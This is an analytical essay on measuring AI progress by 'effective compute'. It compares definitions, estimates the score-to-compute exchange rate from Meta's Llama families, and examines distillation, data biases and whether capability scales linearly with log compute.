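The bookkeeping definition starts from the compute the developer used. If the small model uses the reference architecture and methods, its multipliers are all 1 and its effective compute is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If performance is measured by loss, comparing the model with a compute-optimal reference family gives an equivalent of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The counterfactual definition gives the same lower figure, since it takes F to be the least compute that could have produced the result. Adding a multiplier of 0.5 for training that wasn't compute-optimal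 would make the bookkeeping figure match, but multipliers measured on optimally trained models won't include that correction.

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new safety assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The twofold gap is half of that increase on a log scale, so it is large enough to matter in practice.

Another problem with using a real family as the reference is that its members may be overtrained. Llama-2 7B took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which implies about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. The formula's optimum for that much compute is about 80 tokens per parameter. A model as good as Llama-2 7B therefore has a higher compute equivalent when measured against Llama-2 than against an optimally trained family that uses the same methods.

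The small model needs less than a third as many operations to process each token as its 26-billion-parameter match, so expert judges who weigh economic value could reasonably rank it higher.

### A model that improves by thinking longer

Many current models have settings for how long they think before answering, so one training run can yield several scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reports how a model's estimated ability changes with its thinking budget. On quantitative reasoning, going from the low to the medium setting added an average of 0.37 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4, and going from medium to high added another 0.22. On tasks that depend on world knowledge, going from medium to high added only 0.12 or 0.13, and GPT-5.4 Pro gained just 0.012 from the step to its highest setting.

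A reference-family calculation gives a different equivalent for each setting, and the differences are larger on a set of tests that favors reasoning. To get a single effective-compute figure for the model, someone has to choose a setting. Epoch makes one such choice for the ECI by keeping a model's highest result on each benchmark. Bookkeeping gives the same figure for every setting unless the developer adds a multiplier for longer thinking, which would have to vary with the setting.

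The counterfactual definition handles this case most naturally, because it treats longer thinking as an improvement that has a running cost. Davidson and colleagues report each technique's extra running cost beside its gain. On a set of school mathematics problems, prompting a model to reason step by step was worth about a ninefold increase in training compute and made each answer up to ten times as expensive. Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one that a checker rated highest was worth a more than 26-fold increase, at 200 times the running cost. Training the checker step by step was worth about an eightfold increase and added nothing to the running cost. Its gain is similar to that of step-by-step prompting, but a user who pays for every answer would much prefer it.

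These gains also depend on the amount of running compute. In one set of programming results, a model with 300 million parameters that made a million attempts at each problem outperformed a model with 9 billion parameters that made a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. This result doesn't give a single exchange rate between training and running compute, because the rate depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether a test exists to pick out the good ones. A panel of judges would have to weigh the same trade-off informally.

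### Two recipes whose curves cross

So far each recipe has had a similar slope. If a new recipe has a steeper slope than the old one, its advantage grows with scale, and below some amount of compute it is worse. At compute F, the vertical gap between the two lines is

g = (k_new − k_old) ln F + (b_new − b_old)

The old recipe would need exp(g/k_old) times as much compute to match the new one, while the new recipe could match the old one with compute reduced by a factor of exp(g/k_new). Davidson and colleagues regard these as equally valid versions of the compute-equivalent gain. The two factors are equal only if the slopes k_old and k_new are equal.

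The LSTM and the transformer provide a real example. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast each design's loss approaches its floor as compute grows. The exponents, which play the part of k, were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Their published fits imply the following approximate gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute the LSTM would need | Compute the transformer would save |
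|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 0.4 times | 0.5 times |
| 10^16 | 15 times | 7 times |
| 10^20 | 540 times | 94 times |
| 10^22 | 3,200 times | 340 times |

The lines cross near 10^13 FLOP. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the fits cover runs from 10^16 FLOP upward, so the first row and the last two are extrapolations. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the extrapolations are sensitive to the difference between the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain from all methods at 2023 scale ranged from 485 to 35,860.

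All four definitions still give a number here, but the numbers differ widely. Under the bookkeeping definition, multiplying a transformer run of 10^20 FLOP by the saving measured at 10^16 FLOP gives 7 × 10^20 effective FLOP. The LSTM's curve gives the same model an equivalent of 5.4 × 10^22, more than 70 times as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the bookkeeping formula misspecified for this reason. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while training compute keeps pace, so a developer who stopped scaling up would eventually gain nothing from further discoveries. It also suggests a less pessimistic reading, in which researchers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were planning large runs, and might find methods that favor small ones under a fixed budget.

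Growth rates also depend on the reference when slopes differ. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The compute multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

METR's judged definition uses the curve for the methods available when the earlier model was developed, but it leaves the three months of adaptation open to interpretation. Around 2020, developers following the best published advice made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this balance multiplied effective compute by 3.7 at 2023 scale. The measured scale-up includes that factor if the correction counts as a new discovery, but not if a team could have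 found it during the three months, because it would then belong to the old methods.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats effective compute as a single number, though it acknowledges that progress may depend on scale. It defends this choice on the grounds that the concept is useful and that major AI developers plan with it. This defense is reasonable for a broad economic simulation, where an average is enough, but weaker for a claim about one model, particularly if the reference recipe is old and the extrapolation is long.

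### A capability the old recipe would never reach

Some improvements let a model do things that no amount of extra training would have made possible. A language model that can only produce text can't run a program or look up today's news, however large it is. Davidson and colleagues declined to estimate a compute-equivalent gain for many techniques that turn a model into an agent, because there is no answer to how much compute the plain model would need to match them. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point formally: if a recipe's performance levels off, the gain may be undefined, or, informally, matching it may require infinite compute.

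The straight line C = k ln F + b hides this problem. It never levels off, so solving for F gives a finite number for any score, even one the reference recipe could not achieve. An absurdly large result is one warning sign. A 10-point gain converts to a factor of 7 if k is 5 points per e-fold, 22,000 if k is 1, and nearly 500 million if k is 0.5. Davidson and colleagues got such a result for Minerva, a model that Google trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. They estimated that this extra training, combined with a vote among many attempted answers, was worth a 1,200,000-fold increase in compute on a mathematics benchmark. They considered some of their estimates implausibly high and suspected that the straight line did not describe the real scaling. A huge compute equivalent can mean that a technique is very good, or only that extra compute barely helps on that benchmark.

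One version of the counterfactual still works even if the old recipe can never match the new one. The new recipe may match the old one's best results with less compute, and that saving is finite. However, it covers only capabilities the old recipe could reach, so it leaves out the new capability. Bookkeeping also still gives a total, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the reference recipe could reach the result.

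A composite score can produce a finite equivalent even when an old-style model lacks a capability, because the score averages across benchmarks. If only a few of the benchmarks require that capability, the old-style model could in principle compensate with higher scores on the rest and reach the same C. A panel judging overall economic value might make a similar trade. The two models would then be equivalent in total score or total value, even though they can't do the same things.

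Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead of with a plain language model. Both can then attempt the task, so it makes sense again to ask how much more compute would close the gap. However, this requires a new reference recipe, and FLOP figures measured against it can't continue a series measured against the old one.

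## The exchange rate between score and compute, and the model family that sets it

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same recipe, spending F₁ operations on the weaker one and F₂ on the stronger. Their capabilities are

C₁ = k ln F₁ + b

C₂ = k ln F₂ + b

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes b and leaves ΔC = k ln(F₂/F₁). Solving for the ratio gives

F₂/F₁ = exp(ΔC/k)

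If the two models come from different recipes, F₂ is the stronger model's effective compute, measured against the weaker model's recipe.

The capability index gives ΔC but not k. To measure k, an analyst needs an anchor family, a set of models trained with one recipe at several sizes.

### How Ho and colleagues measured k

Ho and colleagues grouped models by training recipe, plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute within each group, and fitted a straight line with slope k. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA (k = 0.18), Llama 2 (0.20) and Llama 3.1 (0.12). The average, weighted by the number of models in each family, is 0.168.

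The recipes were kept separate because b is constant only within one recipe. Suppose the true k is 0.168, and a developer's next model uses ten times the compute and a better recipe. The extra compute raises the score by 0.39, and the better recipe raises it by 0.2. A line through the two models has a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.168 because its rise includes the gain from the recipe.

The same thing happens with real models. When Ho and colleagues fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate, they got a k of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.24), but they warn that this method is biased upward. They also ran a regression that included release date, so that improvement over time would no longer count as a benefit of compute, and its results imply a k of about 0.12. But compute and methods improved together, so a regression can't reliably separate their effects.

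Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which are trained partly to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The teacher's compute contributes to the student's score but isn't counted in the student's training compute.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high thinking setting, scores 2.65. Dividing the gap of 1.05 by 0.168 gives 6.25 e-folds, or a factor of about 520 in effective compute. This factor varies greatly depending on which model family is used to set the exchange rate.

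| Source of k | k | Value of a tenfold rise in compute | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 units | 190 times |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 units | 340 times |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 units | 520 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 units | 6,300 times |

A published k of 0.12 could have been rounded from anything between 0.115 and 0.125, which would put the last figure anywhere between 4,400 and 9,200. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging the three values of k gives about 520, but averaging the three answers in e-folds gives about 740, and there is no strong reason to prefer either.

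The conversion is much more reliable for small gaps. If k is off by up to 10%, the estimate for a true factor of 520 can fall anywhere from about 290 to 1,040, while the estimate for a true factor of 4 stays between 3.5 and 4.7.

All of these figures assume that GPT-4's recipe scales like one of Meta's, but it may not, since slopes differ between model families. Measuring GPT-4's slope directly would require a family of models trained with its recipe using known amounts of compute. OpenAI has not published one, so the estimates use Meta's slopes instead.

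### The exchange rate in ECI points

The ECI uses a different scale, so k needs converting too. Ho and colleagues list two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 and 1.97, and GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the first and 0.68 above the second. On the ECI, the gap is 20 points. One unit therefore equals about 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on the version, and a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9 or 11 points.

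METR's time horizon gives a second way to get the same number. At the ECI's launch, Epoch AI observed that a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, a doubling takes 0.19 units, so one unit equals about 27 ECI points and a tenfold rise in compute corresponds to about 10 points.

The agreement is reassuring, but the range of 9 to 11 points is approximate because it compares two versions of the scale. The ECI uses more benchmarks than the original fit, a newer statistical model, and possibly a different thinking setting for GPT-5. The range also assumes the average k. Using the k values from the separate families, a tenfold rise in compute corresponds to between 7 and 14 points.

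At the average k, Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 converts to between 130 and 400 times as much effective compute. With the k values for individual model families, the factor could be as low as 60 or as high as 4,400.

### What a good anchor needs

An anchor family should have:

- **Disclosed compute.** Only the ratios between sizes affect k, so an error common to every size is harmless. An error in one model's compute is not.
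- **One recipe.** Every size should have the same design, data and later training, with no help from a bigger model.
- **Several sizes.** These should cover a wide range of compute, so that noise in a single score can't tilt the line much.
- **Scores off the flat ends of benchmarks.** Scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of capability.

Meta discloses enough about its models to calculate their compute. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) all give parameter and token counts, which can be used in the rule compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

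| Family | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute, smallest to largest (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 6.7, 13.0, 32.5, 65.2 | 1.0 or 1.4 | 4.0 × 10^22 to 5.5 × 10^23 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 34, 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | about 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 53 |

Meta also published chip hours for Llama 2, which can be used to check the rule. The 70-billion-parameter model took 9.3 times as many chip hours as the smallest model, while the rule gives a ratio of 10. Using chip hours instead of the rule would change k by only about 3%.

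The recipes are nearly uniform within each family. The two larger LLaMA models trained on 40% more text than the two smaller ones, and the two larger Llama 2 models use a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Neither difference looks large enough to matter much. Llama 3.1 has a more serious problem in its later training, discussed below.

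The small number of model sizes is a weakness. Ho and colleagues count four models in each family, but Meta's paper lists only three sizes of Llama 3.1, so at least one of those four is not a separate size from that release. Meta also never released the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, so outsiders could not test it. In Meta's tests, that model scored 24.2% in mathematics, while the smaller 13-billion-parameter model scored 28.7%, which shows how erratic individual results can be.

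With so few points, one inaccurate score can shift the line. If the capability estimate for the largest of four Llama 2 models were off by 0.1 units, k would change by about 0.04, and the effective-compute estimate for GPT-4 to GPT-5 would go from 190 to roughly 80 or 700, depending on the direction of the error. The 95% intervals that Ho and colleagues publish for each family don't include this uncertainty, because they come from the trend in b with k held fixed.

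On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the LLaMA models' scores rose only from 2.9% to 10.6%, so one more percentage point for the smallest model would cut the implied capability gap by 22%. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, their scores ran from 11.0% to 50.9%, and the same change would cut the gap by about 5%. The Llama 3.1 models have the opposite problem on GSM8K, where their scores of 84.5%, 95.1% and 96.8% approach the 100% maximum.

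### Which way the fixed data biases k

Meta trained every model in a family on about the same amount of text, so the larger models differ mostly in having more parameters. A developer who wanted the best model for a growing compute budget would increase parameters and text together. Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates that a 10-billion-parameter model should train on about 0.22 trillion tokens and a 67-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion. By that standard, the largest LLaMA model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is close to the optimum, while the smallest, trained on 1.0 trillion, used far more text than was efficient.

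The small models are therefore worse than they could have been for their compute, while the large ones are about as good as possible for theirs. This widens the gap between them and makes the line steeper, so k is too high and the compute ratios calculated from it are too low.

A formula for loss gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula in the 2022 paper to data they reconstructed from one of its charts. For N parameters and D tokens, their version is

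loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The Llama 2 models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the last term stays at 0.066. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the middle term from 0.182 to 0.081, a drop of 0.100. If a developer had split the same two compute budgets optimally between parameters and text, the loss would have fallen by only 0.075. Meta's models therefore improved by about a third more than optimally trained ones would have.

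If capability rises in proportion to the fall in loss, then k for Llama 2 should be about 0.15 instead of 0.20, which raises the factor for GPT-4 to GPT-5 from 190 to about 1,100. The same calculation for LLaMA suggests that k was overstated by about 18% and should also be about 0.15. The two families agree better after the correction, which is mildly encouraging.

The direction of the bias is more reliable than its size. With the rounded numbers in the 2022 paper, the overstatement for Llama 2 is only about 3%, and for LLaMA it becomes an understatement of about 3%. Those numbers imply an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, which would mean the largest LLaMA model was trained on too little text. Besiroglu and colleagues show that the rounded numbers fit the data badly and that a refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the 2022 paper's other methods. The refit is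 the better guide, but Meta used different data from DeepMind, and neither formula relates loss to an index score.

If the Llama 2 recipe is defined as "2 trillion tokens at any size", 0.20 is the right slope for it between 7 and 70 billion parameters. But converting GPT-5's score means extending the line far past the largest Llama 2 model, where adding parameters without adding data helps less and less. By the refitted formula, another tenfold increase in parameters on the same text would lower the loss by 0.045, less than half as much as the previous tenfold increase. No number of parameters could remove the 0.066 of loss that comes from the limited text.

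### Why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value

The fixed-data bias makes the Llama 3.1 result harder to explain, because Llama 3.1 should have the highest k of the three families but has the lowest. Its smallest model, with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, is the most overtrained in the comparison. By the refitted formula, the best use of the same compute would have been about 81 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. The bias should therefore be largest for Llama 3.1, around 70% by the same calculation, although 15 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the data used to fit the formula.

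Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the result but kept it because, as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models. Meta's paper gives some reason to doubt that. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on raw text. This may not be distillation in the strict sense, but it affects k in the same way. The small models benefit from compute that isn't counted in their totals, which narrows the gap to the flagship and flattens the line.

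The published scores fit this explanation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the finished models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1%. Scores rose about 6 percentage points per e-fold of compute between the first two models, but only about 2.5 between the last two. On MATH, the gains were about 7 and 3. We would expect this pattern if the flagship had raised both smaller models' scores by similar amounts, because that would shrink only the last step. Benchmark ceilings can't be the whole reason, since these scores are well short of 100%. But a true flattening of the relation between score and log compute would produce the same pattern, and three model sizes are too few to rule that out.

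If the true k were 0.19, midway between the two older families, the Llama 3.1 range of compute should have produced a gap of about 0.75 units. A k of 0.12 implies a gap of about 0.48. Help worth 0.28 units to the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, would account for the difference. That help would be equivalent to about four times the model's training compute, which is a lot but not absurd.

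Better data late in training may also narrow the gap. In an experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training problems to the final phase of pre-training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the flagship barely changed. Meta kept such problems out of the released models' data, but other high-quality text could have had a similar but weaker effect.

A commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* raises a different doubt, that Meta used a lot of compute on the flagship to make up for its poor efficiency. Many people in the field share that view. By itself, this isn't a reason to distrust k, because a recipe that is inefficient at every size has a low b but can still have a normal slope. k would be too low only if the flagship were less efficient than the smaller models in its family, and Meta's own scaling experiments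 suggest it wasn't. For the flagship's compute budget, they suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta used.

Llama 3.1 looks like the worst of the three anchors for measuring k, despite having the widest range of compute. Without it, the average k would be 0.19 and the factor for GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 250, before any correction for fixed data.

### Newer open families and distillation

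Newer families would be attractive anchors because their scores are closer to those of current models, but developers increasingly distill their small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) lists Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the families that benefited from distillation.

In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible next token, whereas in ordinary training it learns only from the token that came next. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that they could predict a student's loss from its size, the amount of text it saw, and the teacher's loss. Two students with the same training compute can therefore differ in capability because one had a better teacher.

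Suppose a family has two models, one with ten times the compute of the other, and a true k of 0.168. The score gap between them should be 0.39 units. If training the small model on the large one's outputs raises its score by 0.1, the gap falls to 0.29 and the measured k to 0.125. The effective-compute factor from GPT-4 to GPT-5 then rises from 520 to about 4,600. Fixed data biases k in the opposite direction, so a family with both problems could give a reasonable k by chance.

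If models of every size learn from the same outside teacher, the direction is harder to predict. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, and that this limit rises with student size. A small student trained on a huge amount of text might gain nothing from the teacher while a larger one still benefits.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total wouldn't fix the problem. Past a certain point a stronger teacher produces a worse student, so the value of extra teacher compute isn't constant. One teacher may also serve many students, and the analyst then has to decide how to divide its compute among them. Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher for a single student is less efficient than training the student directly, so counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student would make the student's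 recipe look worse than ordinary training.

When Ho and colleagues included distilled models again, they added one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its k of 0.15 lowered the average to 0.1625, which raises the factor for GPT-4 to GPT-5 from 520 to about 640. The change is small, but one family with a k in the middle of the existing range isn't enough evidence that distillation has little effect on k.

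*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that base models and their post-trained versions may gain different amounts from extra parameters or training text. An analyst who measures k on base models and applies it to post-trained ones assumes that both gain equally.

The best anchor would be a set of undistilled models, each with the right balance of parameters and training text, and all post-trained the same way. Developers already train such sets for planning, at least up to the post-training stage. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, before committing to the Llama 3.1 flagship. It used these models, along with the benchmark scores of older Llama 2 models, to forecast the flagship's result on ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, and underestimated it only slightly. But models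 that small would score near zero on most of the hard tests in a current index. Training the whole set at a useful scale would mean paying for several large runs mainly to estimate the slope of score against compute.

### Why closed models are hard to use

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell models in several sizes, and those models have plenty of benchmark scores but lack training compute figures. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) had to leave many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, out of Epoch AI's plots of score against compute because there were no compute estimates for them.

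Calculating k requires an accurate compute estimate for each model size. If two models score 0.39 units apart and their true compute ratio is 10, an estimated ratio that is wrong by a factor of 3 could put k anywhere from 0.11 to 0.32. Across Meta's Llama 2 family, by contrast, the two ways of counting compute differ by less than 10%.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the different sizes in a model family share a training recipe. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66. If the smaller model took a tenth of the compute, k would be about 0.05, and converting the score gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would give a compute factor in the billions. More likely, the smaller model was trained with help from a larger one or with a better recipe, but without disclosure nobody outside OpenAI can subtract the effect on its score.

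Even the largest models may have been trained partly on other models' outputs. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a frontier model at release, from GPT-4.5. They also think many recent models were trained on text generated by other models, in amounts that developers rarely publish. An analyst could therefore know the exact FLOP count for a closed model's final training run and still not know how much computation contributed to its score.

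## Whether scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute

Converting GPT-5's score at a rate measured on Meta's models works only if k is accurate and capability keeps rising by the same amount for every e-fold of compute from Meta's models up to GPT-5. The evidence for this steady rise is moderate within a single model family, plentiful but hard to interpret across all models together, and almost absent above the largest anchor model.

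### Within one family

The conversion depends on how scores rise with compute within a model family, because a family holds the training recipe fixed. Ho and colleagues expected capability to be linear in log compute within each family and calculated k on that basis, without checking whether a curve fit better. By their count, each of the three families has four models. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so only two models per family are left to reveal a bend. Together the families span nearly three orders of magnitude, from 4.0 × 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single family spans more than 1.7. Ruan and colleagues also found good straight-line fits in the 21 families they studied, but most of those families had only a few models.

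A substantial bend could go unnoticed in so little data. Suppose that for the Llama 3.1 models, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and each further tenfold increase adds 10% less than the one before. The 70-billion-parameter model would then lie only about 0.014 units above a straight line through the smallest and largest models. If each increase added 30% less than the one before, the gap would be about 0.044 units. An error of 0.05 units in one model's estimated capability would hide either bend.

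Comparing the families weakly suggests that scores flatten at higher compute. Llama 3.1 starts near the amount of compute where the two older families stop, and it has the lowest slope of the three. Diminishing returns to log compute could explain this, but so could Meta's use of the largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones.

### Across all models

When Ho and colleagues plotted every model with a compute estimate, capability again rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They don't state how many models the plot contains, but their comparisons of models with similar compute span about 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a much wider range than any single model family covers.

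This line mixes recipes, however, and it could be straight for reasons that have little to do with compute. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or 1.61 e-folds. Any two quantities that rise steadily over time form a straight line when plotted against each other. Here the slope would be 0.34 units per e-fold, twice the family average, regardless of how much of the gain compute had caused. Scores within individual families could even level off while the overall plot stayed straight, as long as each new recipe made up the difference.

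The fit to all models gave a slope of 0.22, still above the family average of 0.168. One reason is newer training recipes, since Denain found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperformed older models trained with the same amount of compute. Gaps in the data may be another. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader noticed that the best open-weight models seemed to use about a tenth as much compute as the best closed ones. A reply attributed this mainly to missing compute figures for closed models, and to their developers' lack of interest in small training runs. Epoch also tests frontier models first, so its coverage of small models is patchier.

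The smallest and largest training runs on the plot may therefore come from different kinds of developer. If the developers with the largest runs also have the best methods, the line fitted to all models will be steeper than the line for any single training recipe. Adjusting for release date wouldn't fix this, because the developers would still differ within a single year.

A similar difference appears when METR's time horizon replaces the index. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits a line across many models and finds that ten times the compute multiplies task length by about 5. Restricting the data to four GPT models gave a much cleaner line and a factor of only about 3.2. Under the relation that Ho and colleagues found between capability and time horizon, their family average for k implies a factor of 4.2, and their slope for all models implies 6.5. The narrower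 group gives the lower figure in both cases, but four models are very few, and successive GPT models don't share one recipe either.

Individual benchmarks should follow an S-curve against log compute instead of a straight line. Substituting C = k ln F + b into the equation for a benchmark with slope α and difficulty D gives

score = σ(α(k ln F + b − D))

which is a logistic curve in ln F. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use a curve of this general kind. From about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, they estimate how high a benchmark score models can attain at each level of pre-training compute. Their method is compatible with a straight line for capability but doesn't independently confirm it, because they chose a saturating S-curve in advance. They also estimate the upper edge of the scores, where the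 models come from many different recipes.

### How the S-curve sets the size of a step

On an interval scale such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, disputes that the ECI's intervals are real. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how much ability a point represents. Applied to the line between capability and compute, the objection has four steps:

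1. Analysts don't observe capability but infer it from percentages on benchmarks.
2. The logistic curve determines which changes in percentage count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73.1% is one unit of capability, and so is going from 73.1% to 88.1% or from 88.1% to 95.3%.
3. A different curve may fit the scores equally well. For Ho and colleagues, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did. On that line, the same three steps are worth 23.1, 15.0 and 7.2 percentage points, so each is smaller than the last.
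4. A relation that is straight on one of these scales is bent on the other. A straight line against log compute may therefore be partly a product of the chosen curve.

An invented model family with results on a single benchmark shows the effect. The last two columns are scaled so that the first step equals 1 in both.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Capability using the S-curve | Capability using the cut-off line |
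|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10^24 | 88.1% | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 10^25 | 95.3% | 3.00 | 1.96 |

These scores imply steady returns to log compute under the S-curve and sharply diminishing returns under the cut-off line, although the models are the same in both columns.

An analyst has less freedom when many benchmarks overlap. Two models near the top of an easy test may both be in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree. The ECI's equation also gives every benchmark's curve the same shape and varies only its position and steepness. Stretching one end of the capability scale would distort some benchmarks' curves and not others, so the fit would get worse.

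*General capability* accepts that replacing one standard curve with another mostly affects fine detail and does not change the broad trend. It objects more seriously to the S-shape these curves share, which real benchmarks follow only approximately. Without assuming that shape, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. The problem is probably worst at the frontier, where models have mid-range scores on the fewest benchmarks.

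Comparison with an outside measure may not settle the matter. Capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues rises roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. But taking the logarithm is itself a choice of scale, and METR also fits a logistic curve to get its time horizons. *General capability* warns that the two measures may share a distortion, which could explain why both showed an acceleration in 2024.

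The choice of log compute for the other axis can also be disputed. In *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, one participant argues that people design benchmarks not to saturate too soon, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. Another replies that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide when plotted against log compute, whereas against plain compute they would be lopsided, with widths roughly proportional to the compute involved. That is a good reason to prefer log compute as the simpler description, but it doesn't make equal steps on the capability scale equal in any deeper sense.

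### Reading a score off the family's own curve

An analyst can avoid much of this problem by finding the amount of compute at which the anchor family reaches a model's score, which doesn't require using the size of the steps. Replacing every capability C with h(C), where h is any function that preserves order, doesn't change the effective compute. If the family has the same C as the new model at some amount of compute, it also has the same h(C), so the two still match at that amount.

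If a new model scores 81% on the benchmark in the table, it falls between the family members trained on 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP on either scale. Interpolating linearly between those two gives 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP on the S-curve scale and 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP on the other scale. The choice of curve matters a little because the family has no model at exactly 81%, but the neighboring models limit the error. Adding models between those two sizes would reduce it further.

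Suppose the new model scores 98%, higher than any member of the family. Extending the straight line on the S-curve scale gives 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A straight line through the four points on the cut-off scale gives 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than the family's best model used to get a lower score, so a straight line is the wrong shape for that scale. An analyst could fit a curve instead, but the four points don't determine how it continues beyond them.

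Some estimates of progress use, at their core, only the ranking of models. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* picks a capability level and finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The trend through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell at that level, and rescaling the scores without changing their order would not alter it. The overall estimate is less secure because it averages across levels with subjective weights. A different scale would space the levels differently and could suggest different weights.

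### Above the largest anchor model

Meta's three model families don't directly show how scores rise with compute at the frontier, because frontier models used much more compute. The largest run in those families took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while *Slowdown After 2028* informally estimates that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly eight times as much.

The distance in capability is a bigger problem. If Meta's flagship is as capable as GPT-4o, at 1.77, then GPT-5 is 0.88 units above it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at an ECI of 166 in September 2026, which would be about 1.5 units above Meta's flagship. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would be about 1.8 units above, so converting its score means extending the line by almost four times the 0.48 units between Llama 3.1's smallest and largest models.

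The table below shows how much compute the flagship's recipe would need to match the two models if its returns gradually declined. In every row, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond the flagship adds 0.39 units, the amount the average k implies. The rows differ in how much less each later tenfold increase adds.

| Decline in gain per tenfold increase | To match GPT-5 | To match Claude Fable 5.2 |
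|---|---|---|
| None (a straight line) | 190 times the flagship's compute | 45,000 times |
| 10% | 280 times | 900,000 times |
| 20% | 520 times | about 10^12 times |
| 30% | 1,600 times | no amount is enough |

These declines are only illustrative, but the four model sizes in a typical anchor family couldn't rule out even the steepest one. For GPT-5, that uncertainty changes its compute equivalent by a factor of up to about nine. For Claude Fable 5.2, an equivalent may not exist at all, because with a 30% decline the recipe's scores level off about 1.3 units above the flagship's.

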